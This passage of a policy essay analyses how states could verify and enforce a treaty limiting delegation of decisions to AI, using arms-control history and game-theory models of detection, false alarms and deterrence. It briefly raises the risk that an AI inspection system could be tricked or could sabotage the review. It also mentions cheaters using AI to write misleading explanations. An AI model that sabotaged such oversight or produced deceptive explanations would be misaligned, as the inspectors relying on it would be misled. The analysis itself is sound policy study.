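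The commission worked less well when answering a question would have revealed intelligence. Krass describes a dispute over coded signals from Soviet missile tests. The two sides had agreed not to encode signals where doing so impeded verification. The Soviets reportedly asked which data the Americans needed, and the Americans were reluctant to say because that would have exposed their methods. Inspectors of a delegation limit would face this problem constantly. If they explain that four-second approvals look suspicious, the other state can have its officers wait a few minutes before approving each decision.

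Clearer drafting would prevent some disputes, but exact definitions invite the other side to design around them. For this reason, Graybeal thought it wise that SALT I had not defined too exactly what counted as testing a radar for missile defense. Vague language makes suspicious practices easier to challenge, but it also gives the accused more to argue about.

### How existing attitudes shape the verdict

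Krass attributed the habit of reading evidence to fit existing attitudes partly to how intelligence agencies work. Junior analysts get into serious trouble for missing something, so they pass on a great deal. Their superiors are more afraid of bothering leaders with weak reports, so they mostly forward whatever fits the prevailing view. Krass thought this filtering helped explain why Reagan's officials and their predecessors reached opposite conclusions about Soviet compliance.

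He pictured a treaty as a core of clearly forbidden conduct surrounded by a "penumbra of doubtful conduct", where most disputes arise. Governments that value the treaty will judge such conduct more leniently than those that dislike it. He therefore wanted the parties to presume innocence and consult privately before accusing anyone.

The argument persuasively describes how governments behave, but a lenient government can be wrong too. Krass's own example of a doubtful case was a large Soviet radar, almost certainly the one at Krasnoyarsk, that American analysts considered illegal and Moscow could explain as a space tracker. The officials who suspected a violation were right, whatever their reasons.

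Krass also discussed assigning some analysts to challenge the prevailing view, but warned that political pressure could corrupt the arrangement. For a delegation limit, governments could also write down in advance what they would expect to see from a complying rival. Four-second approvals look like proof of cheating to an official who distrusts the rival and like overwork to one who negotiated the agreement. If both have to state beforehand how many such approvals an honest organization would produce, either will find it harder to change the standard afterwards.

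### Ways to settle a doubt

A *challenge inspection* lets one party demand access to a place it finds suspicious. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) notes that states have rarely used such inspections and calls for more effort to present them as a way of resolving ambiguity, not as an accusation to avoid at all costs. Quotas might help, because if each state had to make four unannounced visits a year to places of its choice, a visit would not by itself imply suspicion. New START allowed each side up to 18 ordinary inspections a year, and Ifft reports that both used all of them. But inspectors see only how people work during the visit, and the doubtful approvals may be months old.

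The parties could also agree beforehand on evidence that would clear the accused. START and New START provided for *exhibitions*, in which a party displayed a new or modified weapon for the other to examine. An op-ed in The Moscow Times (2018) called for something similar in the INF dispute, answering Russia's assertion about the 9M729 missile's range with "OK, show that."

A test to clear the officer with the four-second approvals might use 20 recommendations with planted flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of such flaws, a careless one catches 40 percent, and passing requires catching at least 12. The careful reviewer would pass 99 percent of the time and the careless one about 6 percent. The test separates them well if they review as they usually do, but an officer who expects it will read more carefully. Passing would therefore show that he can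 review recommendations, but not whether he did so last spring.

Graded findings let a government report a doubt without calling it a violation. In 1985 the Reagan administration rated its 14 charges against the Soviet Union as certain, probable, possible or questionable. It had called the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985. Grading is more honest than choosing between guilty and innocent, but a government can easily adjust the grades for political reasons unless each corresponds to a stated probability.

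In the example of the two states, an alarm from the running sum implied a 32 percent chance of cheating, and a positive follow-up raised this to 79 percent. The parties could call the first result an "open question" and the second a "serious concern", and agree on a different next step for each. Without agreed steps, a government can keep reporting serious concerns for years while the rival's lead grows.

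### When the dispute outlasts the deadline

The silo question took about four years and the radar and missile disputes about six. A compounding lead becomes dangerous in 22 months and an accelerating one in 12.5. If the running sum raises its alarm after seven months, roughly its average, and the response needs six months to work, the time left for settling the dispute is

22 − 7 − 6 = 9 months under compounding growth, and 12.5 − 7 − 6 = −0.5 months under accelerating growth.

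Waiting for the next regular session of a body that meets twice a year could use up most of the nine months. The parties would need a faster procedure, and they have several options.

The parties could apply *interim limits* while they settle the dispute. The 1976 agreement to hold back submarines until the Soviets had dismantled the old launchers was one such limit. Under a limit on delegation, the suspected laboratory might have to send every large training run to two reviewers who don't see the AI's recommendation. If this halves the cheater's extra growth rate until the response takes effect, the time available to settle the dispute rises from nine months to about 24 under compounding growth, and from zero to about three months under accelerating growth.

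One objection is that an honest state would be slowed down for no reason, and its rival might raise disputes just to cause that delay. The inspectors would also have to verify the interim limit, which could be as hard as verifying the original one. A cheater could secretly have AI advise the two reviewers.

*Automatic extra access* would spare the parties an argument over whether to allow an inspection. An alarm might entitle inspectors to interview reviewers and run the planted-flaw test within two weeks. This would help most when the facts are in doubt, but would do little to settle a dispute over what the text means. It would also benefit a state that wanted to see its rival's research, so the agreement would have to cap the number of extra inspections. The host could still refuse inspections, as Russia did in 2022, but the refusal would then be an open breach of the agreement.

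A *burden of explanation* would require the inspected state to account for suspicious records within, say, 30 days. This is attractive because that state has the logs and witnesses, but even a compliant state may be unable to prove that it did not delegate decisions to AI. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, although inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are large. Inspectors can at least search the places where a missile would fit, but an officer who agreed with the AI after careful thought may leave the same records as one who agreed without thinking.

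Requiring states to explain suspicious records could even favor the cheater. The honest state produces about 48 such records a year, and if it can explain three-quarters of them, 12 remain. If the cheater produces 72 but has AI write convincing explanations for nine-tenths of them, only about seven remain. A fairer rule would require states to preserve and hand over specified records, and would treat only a failure to do so as a breach.

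*Fixed deadlines* would stop the accused from prolonging the dispute, but they would not make the facts available any sooner. The United States needed more than two months to rule out a nuclear test after the 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, and far longer to correct its estimates of Soviet test yields. The outcome would therefore often depend on the rule for cases still unresolved at the deadline. If such cases lapse, the accused has reason to stall until then, and if the accused automatically loses, the accuser has no reason to accept a good explanation.

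A more defensible rule would start interim limits and extra access on the day of the alarm and end both after three months unless the follow-up produced a serious concern. To prevent harassment, the agreed statistical test should trigger these measures, not a government's complaint. The running sum raises a false alarm about an honest state roughly once a decade, so that state would spend about three months per decade, or 2.5 percent of the time, under undeserved restrictions. That seems tolerable as long as the honest rate stays at 2 percent. If lawful use of AI raised that rate to 2.5 percent and nobody corrected the baseline, the restrictions would come much more often, and the honest state would have good reason to stop accepting them.

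## Testing whether the agreement holds

A state will stay in the agreement only while it expects to do better by complying than by cheating or leaving. Inspections make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of detection, but they also make compliance less attractive through false alarms and the restrictions that follow them.

### What a cheater can expect to gain

Game theorists would say the two states are playing a *repeated game with imperfect monitoring*. Each month, each state chooses to comply or cheat, and sees only imperfect evidence of the other's choice. Cheating brings a gain now but risks losing the agreement later, so a state complies if it values the later months enough.

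Let *b* be the gain from the first month of cheating, *g* the rate at which the monthly gain grows, and *p* the chance of detection in a given month. Let *d* be the discount factor, which measures how much a state values a gain next month compared with the same gain this month. If *d* is 0.99, next month's gain counts for 1 percent less.

The cheater gets *b* in the first month. It gets *b*(1 + *g*) in the second, but only if it has escaped detection, and it values that gain slightly less because it comes later. Each month's expected gain is therefore the previous month's multiplied by *d*(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*). If this multiplier is below 1, the expected gain before detection adds up to

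*b* / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*)).

If the multiplier is 1 or more, later months are worth at least as much as earlier ones, so the sum grows without limit and no finite penalty deters cheating.

Under accelerating growth, the cheater's extra growth rate rises by about 8.7 percent a month, so take *g* = 0.087. With *d* = 0.99, the chance of detection must then exceed

1 − 1/(0.99 × 1.087) = 7.1 percent a month.

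The simplest rule for inspectors, an alarm at ten or more suspicious cases among 200 files, detects the cheater 8.4 percent of the time, only just above this minimum. A sample of 800 files does slightly better than 28 percent. The table gives the expected gain as a multiple of the first month's gain. (These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.)

| Monthly chance of detection | Steady | Compounding | Accelerating |
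|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 19 | No limit |
| 8.4% | 11 | 12 | 70 |
| 28% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

With good monitoring, it hardly matters how the gains grow, because the cheater rarely lasts long enough to reach the large ones.

To deter cheating, the expected gain must be smaller than the expected loss. Suppose the agreement is worth *v* a month to each state and ends for good when inspectors detect a violation. A state that always complies gets *v*/(1 − *d*), or 100*v*. A cheater gets *v* only until detection, plus whatever it gains by cheating. It prefers to comply if

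*v*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *v*/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)) + *b*/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*)).

At 8.4 percent detection under accelerating growth, the condition becomes 100*v* ≥ 10.7*v* + 70*b*, so the agreement holds only if the first month's gain is less than about 1.3 times the agreement's monthly value. At 28 percent detection, the gain can be up to about 22 times that value.

The result for an 8.4 percent monthly detection chance is fragile. If the monthly gain grew by 10.3 percent instead of 8.7, the expected total gain would have no limit. Some estimates of how much AI speeds up research implied that the extra pace grew at a continuous rate of 2.5 a year, or about 23 percent a month. At that rate, deterrence would need a monthly detection chance above 18 percent.

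### Gains that level off and leads that last

The model's main weakness is that it lets gains grow forever, whereas real gains eventually level off because a state has only so many decisions to delegate. Suppose the monthly gain grows by 8.7 percent a month for two years and then stays level. With an 8.4 percent monthly chance of detection, the expected total gain falls from 70 times the first month's gain to 28 times. With a 5 percent chance, it falls from unlimited to 60 times. A large enough penalty would therefore always deter cheating in principle, though the two states might be unable to impose one that large.

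The chance of detection also changes. It probably rises as a cheater delegates more and leaves more traces, but it may fall over time if the cheater uses a secret laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones. An agreement that deterred cheating when the states signed it could therefore stop deterring it even if neither state's intentions change.

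Daley observes that states have reason to accept monitoring when they expect any lead to be temporary. The problem is more serious if a lead could become lasting and decisive, because the state that expects to win it then has little reason to take part.

The model can include such a prize. Suppose a cheater that escapes 12 monthly inspections wins a lasting advantage worth *W* and gains nothing before then. If each inspection has an 8.4 percent chance of detecting it, the cheater has a 35 percent chance of escaping all 12, and the agreement deters it only if *W* is less than about 300 times the agreement's monthly value. If the detection rate is 28 percent, the chance of escape falls to 2 percent and the limit on *W* rises to about 5,600 times the monthly value. Even the higher limit would be too low to deter a government that expected AI to settle the rivalry for good. Deterrence therefore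 depends partly on what governments believe about AI, which inspectors cannot change.

### How false alarms shorten the agreement

The calculations so far assume that a complying state never sets off an alarm. In fact, the ten-case rule gives a false alarm in about 0.8 percent of honest months. If any alarm ends the agreement, it lasts

1 / 0.0081 = 123 months,

or about ten years, on average. With *q* as the monthly chance of a false alarm, the agreement is worth *v*/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) to a complying state. That comes to about 55*v* instead of 100*v*, a loss of about 45 percent, although nobody has cheated.

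This counts alarms about only one of the two states. If each state inspects the other and an alarm about either ends the agreement, the agreement lasts about five years on average and loses 62 percent of its value.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, as they do in inspection games. At 8.4 percent detection and without false alarms, the agreement can deter cheating that gains a state up to 1.27 times the agreement's monthly value in the first month. Counting false alarms, even those about only one state, lowers that limit to 0.64 times.

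### Green and Porter's temporary punishment

The agreement needn't end at the first alarm. A better design comes from the economics of cartels, which *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies. Firms in a cartel hold back output to keep the price high, but each could profit by secretly selling more. They see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price may mean that a member has cheated or only that customers are buying less.

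The firms therefore agree on a *trigger price*. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period, then go back to limiting their sales. A firm that sells too much makes a period of competition more likely. The arrangement works if this added risk costs the firm at least as much as the extra sales bring in.

In the model's equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every punishment. The firms know this and punish anyway. If they excused low prices whenever they believed everyone had complied, a firm could sell more without being punished, and the restraint would collapse. In Green and Porter's example, a punishment has a 2.5 percent chance of being triggered each week and lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These numbers are close to estimates for an American railway cartel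 of the 1880s.

The equivalent for a delegation limit would be to suspend the agreement for a fixed time after an alarm and then restore it. The table compares suspensions of different lengths under accelerating growth, assuming that a state cheats until the first alarm and complies once the agreement resumes. All values are multiples of the agreement's monthly value.

| Suspension after an alarm | Value to a complying state | Largest first-month gain deterred at 8.4% detection | Largest first-month gain deterred at 28% detection |
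|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 85 | 0.21 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 73 | 0.38 | 7.0 |
| Permanent | 55 | 0.64 | 11.7 |

A one-year suspension preserves most of the agreement's value for honest states, but with weak monitoring it deters cheating only when the gains are very small. With better monitoring, the same suspension deters more cheating than permanently ending the agreement does with weak monitoring. The states can therefore rely on a lenient punishment only if they can detect cheating fairly well.

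Green and Porter assume a stable industry, so a price war leaves the firms in a cartel where they began. But if two states suspend the limit and delegate freely for a year, both will have advanced their AI, and neither can undo what it has learned. Repeated suspensions would therefore gradually defeat the limit's purpose. A temporary penalty that left the limit in force, such as a year's loss of access to the other state's markets, would suit states better, provided the loss was large enough to deter cheating.

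Temporary punishment also requires both sides to know when an alarm has occurred, because they have to stop and resume together. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) describes a related result for "tripwires", thresholds that trigger a response. A tripwire can deter gradual encroachment if extreme readings are strong evidence of a violation, both sides see the readings, and both care enough about the future. If only the defender sees them, it is tempted to ignore a bad reading, because if the tripwire is deterring the rival, the reading is probably bad luck. The rival can predict this, so the tripwire no longer deters it. This supports having both states calculate the alarm from the same records, although sharing those records reveals more of what each side knows.

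### Why a good compliance record can mislead

Two states could avoid needing strong punishment by agreeing on a limit that requires them to give up little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, suspected that many states do this. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Those scholars held that most violations come from unclear texts, limited capacity or unexpected social and economic changes, and that states should treat violations as problems to solve together.

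Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the explanation. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes, when an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. They defined a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement because states gain little by cheating on them.

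In one example, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut needs the threat of a punishment lasting two periods, and even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

A delegation limit can get deeper even if its text stays the same. In the earlier example of a 100-day research project, delegating half of the reserved decisions made the cheater 5 percent faster at first and 31 percent faster once AI had sped up the other work. The limit reserves the same decisions for humans in both cases, but complying with it means giving up much more speed in the second. Several years of compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement will hold later. The states would need to strengthen monitoring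 or penalties as AI improved, even if neither had ever cheated.

### Insurance that looks like cheating

An agreement can also fail when both states would prefer to keep it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a lab or country that slowed down alone could be defeated. This description fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would rather race even if it were certain the others would slow down. It also fits a case in which each would slow down given that certainty, so the main obstacle is suspicion and the remedy is reassurance.

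*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models an arms race of the second kind. Each side almost certainly prefers that neither arm, but will arm if it thinks the other will. There is a small chance that a given side will arm whatever the other does.

A simple version of this game, of the kind that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze, shows how much suspicion an agreement can withstand. Suppose a state gets 1 if both comply, 0 if both delegate, 0.6 if it alone delegates and −4 if it alone complies. Let *m* be its estimate of the chance that its rival is secretly delegating. Complying is better if

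(1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × (−4) ≥ (1 − *m*) × 0.6,

which requires *m* to be no more than about 9 percent. A state with the 5 percent suspicion used earlier would comply. After an alarm from the running sum, which raises that suspicion to about 32 percent, it would not. Even if a follow-up inquiry found nothing, its suspicion would fall only to about 9.5 percent, still slightly too high. These payoffs are invented, but the general point is sound: when being cheated on is costly, modest doubts are enough to make a well-meaning state stop complying.

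In practice the state would probably hedge before it gave up on the agreement. It might let AI make a few reserved decisions so that its staff had some practice if the agreement collapsed. Suppose each state delegates 1 percent of its reserved decisions as insurance, plus a fraction *k* of whatever it believes the other delegates. If both judge correctly, each ends up delegating a share *x*, in percent, where

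*x* = 1 + *kx*, so *x* = 1/(1 − *k*).

Both settle at 2 percent if *k* is 0.5 and at 5 percent if *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, they never settle, and each round of insurance leads to more.

A state that delegated 5 percent of its decisions as insurance would appear to be cheating deliberately. In the example, delegation on that scale can raise the rate of suspicious records to 3 percent, which inspectors treat as a sign of hidden delegation. The state would have violated the agreement, but inspectors would be wrong to infer that it was trying to win a decisive lead.

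Small errors in estimating how much the rival delegates also grow. If each state thinks the other delegates one percentage point more than it does, the shares at *k* = 0.8 settle at 9 percent instead of 5. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* identifies four sources of uncertainty in arms races: imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All of them would affect a delegation limit. Problems of control may matter most, because a laboratory can hand decisions to AI without its government knowing, and the rival will tend to read this as government policy.

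A state could try to reverse the process by cutting its own delegation and waiting for the other to follow. This is *tacit bargaining*, in which states try to influence each other through actions more than through diplomacy. *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke 1990) applies it to arms races and to maintaining treaties. An earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, uses a simulated arms race to compare strategies. One strategy matches the rival's last change in arms, while a more cautious one answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller gesture.

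Caution protects a state from exploitation, but it also limits what bargaining can achieve. If each reply is half the size of the last, a first cut of one percentage point leads the two states together to cut only two points in total. The article also assumes that the states have a biased view of each other. It notes that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, while assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. Tacit bargaining is also poorly suited to hidden delegation, because the rival may not notice a cut in something it could barely see.

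### Errors that only one side can see

Whether a false alarm does lasting harm depends a good deal on whether the accused knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a series of encounters in which one party may mistake the other's peaceful action for an aggressive one. If both parties mean well and can see the mistake, they eventually return to cooperation, because each understands why the other has turned hostile and keeps acting peacefully until the other recognizes those actions as peaceful.

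If only one party sees the misleading evidence, the dispute can become permanent. Suppose that state A complies, but a false alarm leads state B to think otherwise. B says nothing and starts delegating as a precaution. A detects this and, not knowing about the alarm, concludes that B was never sincere. When A then starts delegating too, B takes this as confirmation of the alarm, and each state sincerely believes that the other cheated first.

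Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze a model in which each party remembers only the other's last move, as might happen when new officials inherit a dispute without knowing how it started. Cooperation breaks down after a mistake and resumes once there have been so many chances for a mistake that hostility is no longer strong evidence of the other side's intentions. Making false alarms rarer therefore helps less than one might expect, because cooperation takes longer to resume after each one.

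With the payoffs above, a 5 percent prior and a false alarm chance of 0.8 percent a month, the states try again every 31 months under the formula. Halving the false alarm rate lengthens this to 61 months, because alarms are more convincing when fewer of them are false. The states are in conflict about 12 percent of the time in both cases, because conflicts at the lower rate are half as frequent but last about twice as long.

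The exact figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that inspectors never miss a real violation and that governments remember only the last move, when they usually remember more. The result is still a good reason to work on trust as well as accuracy, because conflict in the model disappears if both the error rate and the initial suspicion approach zero, but not if the error rate alone does. A state that tells its rival about each alarm before it starts hedging also gives the rival a chance to understand the hedging.

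### Acting before the rival is ahead

Besides insuring itself, a suspicious state might sabotage its rival's data centers, cut off supplies or, at the extreme, attack before the rival's lead becomes dangerous. Such *preventive action* can appeal even to a state that is satisfied with its present position but expects it to get worse.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. In their model, if a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to complete the shift before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Secrecy can therefore endanger an honest state, because its rival can't rule out cheating.

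Bas and Coe (2016) add time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, where one state works on a nuclear weapon while another observes its efforts and progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the program advances and when the observer finds out. The observer may wait too long and be surprised by a finished bomb, or attack a program that was far from success.

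Waiting makes sense for a nuclear program because an attack is costly and the program may stall. It works less well for hidden delegation, which has no final step like assembling a bomb. If growth accelerates, an observer that waits for a measurable lead of 10 percent would act after about eight months. The lead would become significant four and a half months later, but in the example a response takes six months to work, so the observer would have to act on suspicious files before it could measure any lead.

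Better intelligence does not always help. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of an article by Bas and Coe, notes that better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to strike may have unintended effects, since a policy that discourages one potential proliferator may encourage another. Under a limit on delegating decisions to AI, a state that learned its rival was about to detect its cheating might delegate faster to get as far ahead as possible before the rival responded.

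Negotiating after a violation could also encourage cheating. In another article, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear program are most likely when the program is rudimentary or seems close to success. The late deals carry harsher threats but have to offer the state more. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and continue its program. A delegation agreement would have the same problem if states expected a cheater with a 15 percent lead to get better terms than a state that had always complied.

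Preventive war is much less plausible between the United States and China than against a state without nuclear weapons. An attack on data centers could lead to a nuclear war that no lead in AI would justify. A state that fears cheating is more likely to respond preventively by exceeding the delegation limit first, which is easy to do, easy to deny and hard to distinguish from the cheating it fears.

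### Whether slow shifts are safer than sudden ones

The usual view is that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones, because a slow shift leaves time for inspections and negotiations, and for the weaker side to build up its own forces. A state is also unlikely to risk war over one more month of small losses.

Krainin (2015) disagrees, finding that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. This is because a state looking ahead compares acting now with the whole decline it expects.

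A rough calculation shows how slow a shift can be and still create this incentive. Suppose a state could secure 70 percent of whatever is in dispute by acting now, at a cost equal to 20 percent, for a net 50 percent. If it waits *N* months, its rival's lead will leave it with only 20 percent from then on. Assume, very generously, that the rival offers it everything in dispute until then. With *d* = 0.99, waiting is worth

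100 − 80 × 0.99^*N* percent.

This is less than 50 percent if *N* is below about 47 months. Even a shift that took almost four years could therefore give the state a reason to act early, and both the compounding and accelerating patterns are much faster. If the loss from acting were 70 percent or more, as it surely would be in a war between nuclear powers, the state would always do better to wait.

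The slowness of a shift protects the agreement mainly when both states can see the shift happening. They can then adjust the terms before the loss becomes large, as long as the state pulling ahead can credibly promise not to exploit its lead later. If the shift is hidden, a slow start delays the evidence as well as the danger, and the other state may not learn of the shift until the remaining decline is fast.

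In military command, by contrast, a state could gain its full eight minutes within a day. Its rival might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis or to remove human approval from its own forces. Forces that can survive the delay reduce that pressure, because their commanders lose little by waiting to find out whether the other side has cheated.

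## Changing the agreement when verification falls short

In the example, whose figures are illustrative, inspectors have 3.5 months to detect hidden delegation if the cheater's lead accelerates, and sampling 200 files a month gives them only about one chance in four. Negotiators who learn this before signing can ask for more monitoring, rewrite the limit so that it needs less, or settle for a different standard. More monitoring is the natural first step, since sampling 800 files a month would raise the three-month chance of detection to 81 percent. But the other state may refuse more monitoring even if it intends to comply.

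### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that access which reveals compliance also reveals secrets, which the inspecting state can exploit in an arms race or a war.

In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watcher detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. Let *G* be what success is worth compared with being caught, and *S* the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out discounting and the cost of the program, the first state complies if

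(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G*.

If λ is 5 percent, τ must be at least 21 percent when success is worth five times the reward, and at least 47 percent when it is worth ten times the reward.

The access a deal allows also has a maximum, because the watcher learns more as access grows, and at some point it would gain more by attacking or outbuilding the other state than by keeping the deal. A deal needs a level of access between the minimum and the maximum. If the honest state needs to see 800 files a month, but its rival believes that showing more than 500 would give away its best research methods, no number of files satisfies both.

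This problem was severe in Iraq in the 1990s. To rule out banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programs. The same office guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, although it had suspended its programs by 1996. Iraq planned to resume them once sanctions ended, so American suspicion wasn't baseless. Files on reserved decisions also combine evidence and secrets, because the record of who approved a large training run usually explains what the run is for.

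The INF negotiators avoided the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing details of the permitted ones.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes a possible equivalent for AI laboratories. An AI system would read all the code and research documents and report only apparent violations to inspectors. In the example, it could read 800 files a month and flag about 16 if the state is honest and 24 if it is cheating. However, both states would have to trust the system. Scher points out that somebody must make sure it runs every time, nobody can trick it, and it does not sabotage the review itself.

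Informants would expose fewer research secrets than files do. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews closer to ready than technical monitoring of AI chips, which a cheater could probably circumvent until much more research is done. Suppose 50 people know about an order to delegate secretly, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that at least one reports it within three months is 1 − 0.99^150 = 78 percent. That is almost as good as quadrupling the sample of files, but a loyal group would be much less likely to talk. Informants would also do little to detect delegation that nobody ordered, since officers who gradually stop reading what they sign may not know they have anything to report.

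Coe and Vaynman assume that a state willing to open itself completely to inspection could always prove its compliance. That assumption is reasonable for missiles, but an inspector sitting beside an officer can't see whether the officer weighed the AI's recommendation or just accepted it. For some reserved decisions, even two states with no secrets might be unable to reach the minimum level of monitoring.

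### How the problems feed each other

Daley adds that fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter verification, and the demand for more access revives the fear of espionage. In the example, a worried state might offer 400 files a month instead of 800. This would cut the chance of detecting cheating within three months from 81 to about 53 percent, and opponents could fairly say that inspectors would miss nearly half of all cheaters in that time.

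AI speeds up this cycle because the tools that find violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs. Even summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing power is. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data in a few years, using better AI.

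The cycle is plausible, but Daley does not show that it has ever happened in full, and in the INF talks, narrower inspections reassured both sides instead. Daley similarly proposes that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

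### Making less verification sufficient

If a state won't grant more access, the agreement could instead be changed so that the state gains less from cheating or cheating leaves clearer signs. Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, less monitoring is then enough. The table lists five such changes and the quantity each would change in the example.

| Change | Quantity affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
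| Reserve fewer, graver decisions | Suspicious records when a state cheats | 3% | 6% |
| Ban a more visible supporting activity | Suspicious records when a state complies | 2% | 0.5% |
| Limit computing power | Time to significance under accelerating growth | 12.5 months | 18.5 to 22 months |
| Prepare a fast response | Time before the response takes effect | 6 months | 2 months |
| Allow both sides an equal margin | Cheater's extra growth rate at the start | 10% a year | 5% a year, if returns diminish |

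**The parties could limit the agreement to fewer, graver decisions.** Suppose that the agreement reserves 2,000 decisions a month and the cheater delegates 100 of them. If 22 percent of the delegated decisions and 2 percent of the others look suspicious, the overall rate is the usual 3 percent. If the parties keep only the 500 gravest decisions and the cheater still delegates the same 100, those 100 make up a fifth of the list. The suspicious share rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6 percent, or an average of 12 cases in a sample of 200. The simple rule of raising an alarm at ten cases would then have a 76 percent chance of catching this cheater each month, up from 8.4 percent.

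In 1963, the nuclear powers narrowed their proposed test ban by leaving out underground tests. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried Moscow. But the United States began preparing higher-yield underground tests the month it signed. A short list of decisions reserved for humans would similarly shift delegation to the decisions left off the list, and those can determine the grave decisions in advance. In the trial with randomly assigned advice, the AI's leanings on four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations.

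**Visible supporting activities.** Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on producing fissile material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production takes large plants and a long time. The parties to a delegation limit could similarly forbid AI to draft any proposal for a reserved decision. AI-written text in a file would then be a breach in itself, and fewer honest records would look suspicious. If the share of honest records that look suspicious fell to 0.5 percent and cheating still added one percentage point, three months of files would contain on average three suspicious cases under compliance and nine under cheating. An alarm set at eight cases would catch a cheater 68 percent of the time instead of 27 percent, with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent.

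The objection to a broader ban is that it also removes lawful benefits. In the 1920s the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but Coe and Vaynman note that the economic loss might have been too high. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this reluctance to limit valuable civilian uses as a general dilemma, because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. A ban on AI drafts would also give up a large benefit, since AI help greatly reduced serious errors in the trial.

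**Computing power.** A limit on chips could leave more time for detection, because a laboratory that can't run more experiments gains less from deciding faster. If the limit halved the cheater's extra growth rate at the start, the time to significance under accelerating growth would rise from 12.5 to 18.5 months, leaving 9.5 months for detection. If it instead kept the extra rate from rising, growth would follow the compounding pattern, leaving 13 months.

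Chips are fairly easy to detect in large numbers but not in small ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow no more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight such chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them at that scale takes much more computing power. A limit would therefore probably slow a cheater's research but not stop it.

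**A fast response.** If the response took two months instead of six, inspectors could add up seven monthly samples before the deadline in the case of accelerating growth, and would catch the cheater about 59 percent of the time with a false alarm rate near 1 percent. Smith's 1963 *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* preferred a nuclear test moratorium with no inspections and "a high readiness to test" to a poorly inspected ban that made people complacent. Readiness looks like preparation for cheating, however, and it may also fall short when needed, because staff who have only rehearsed with an AI system will probably use it less well than a rival who has relied on it for a year.

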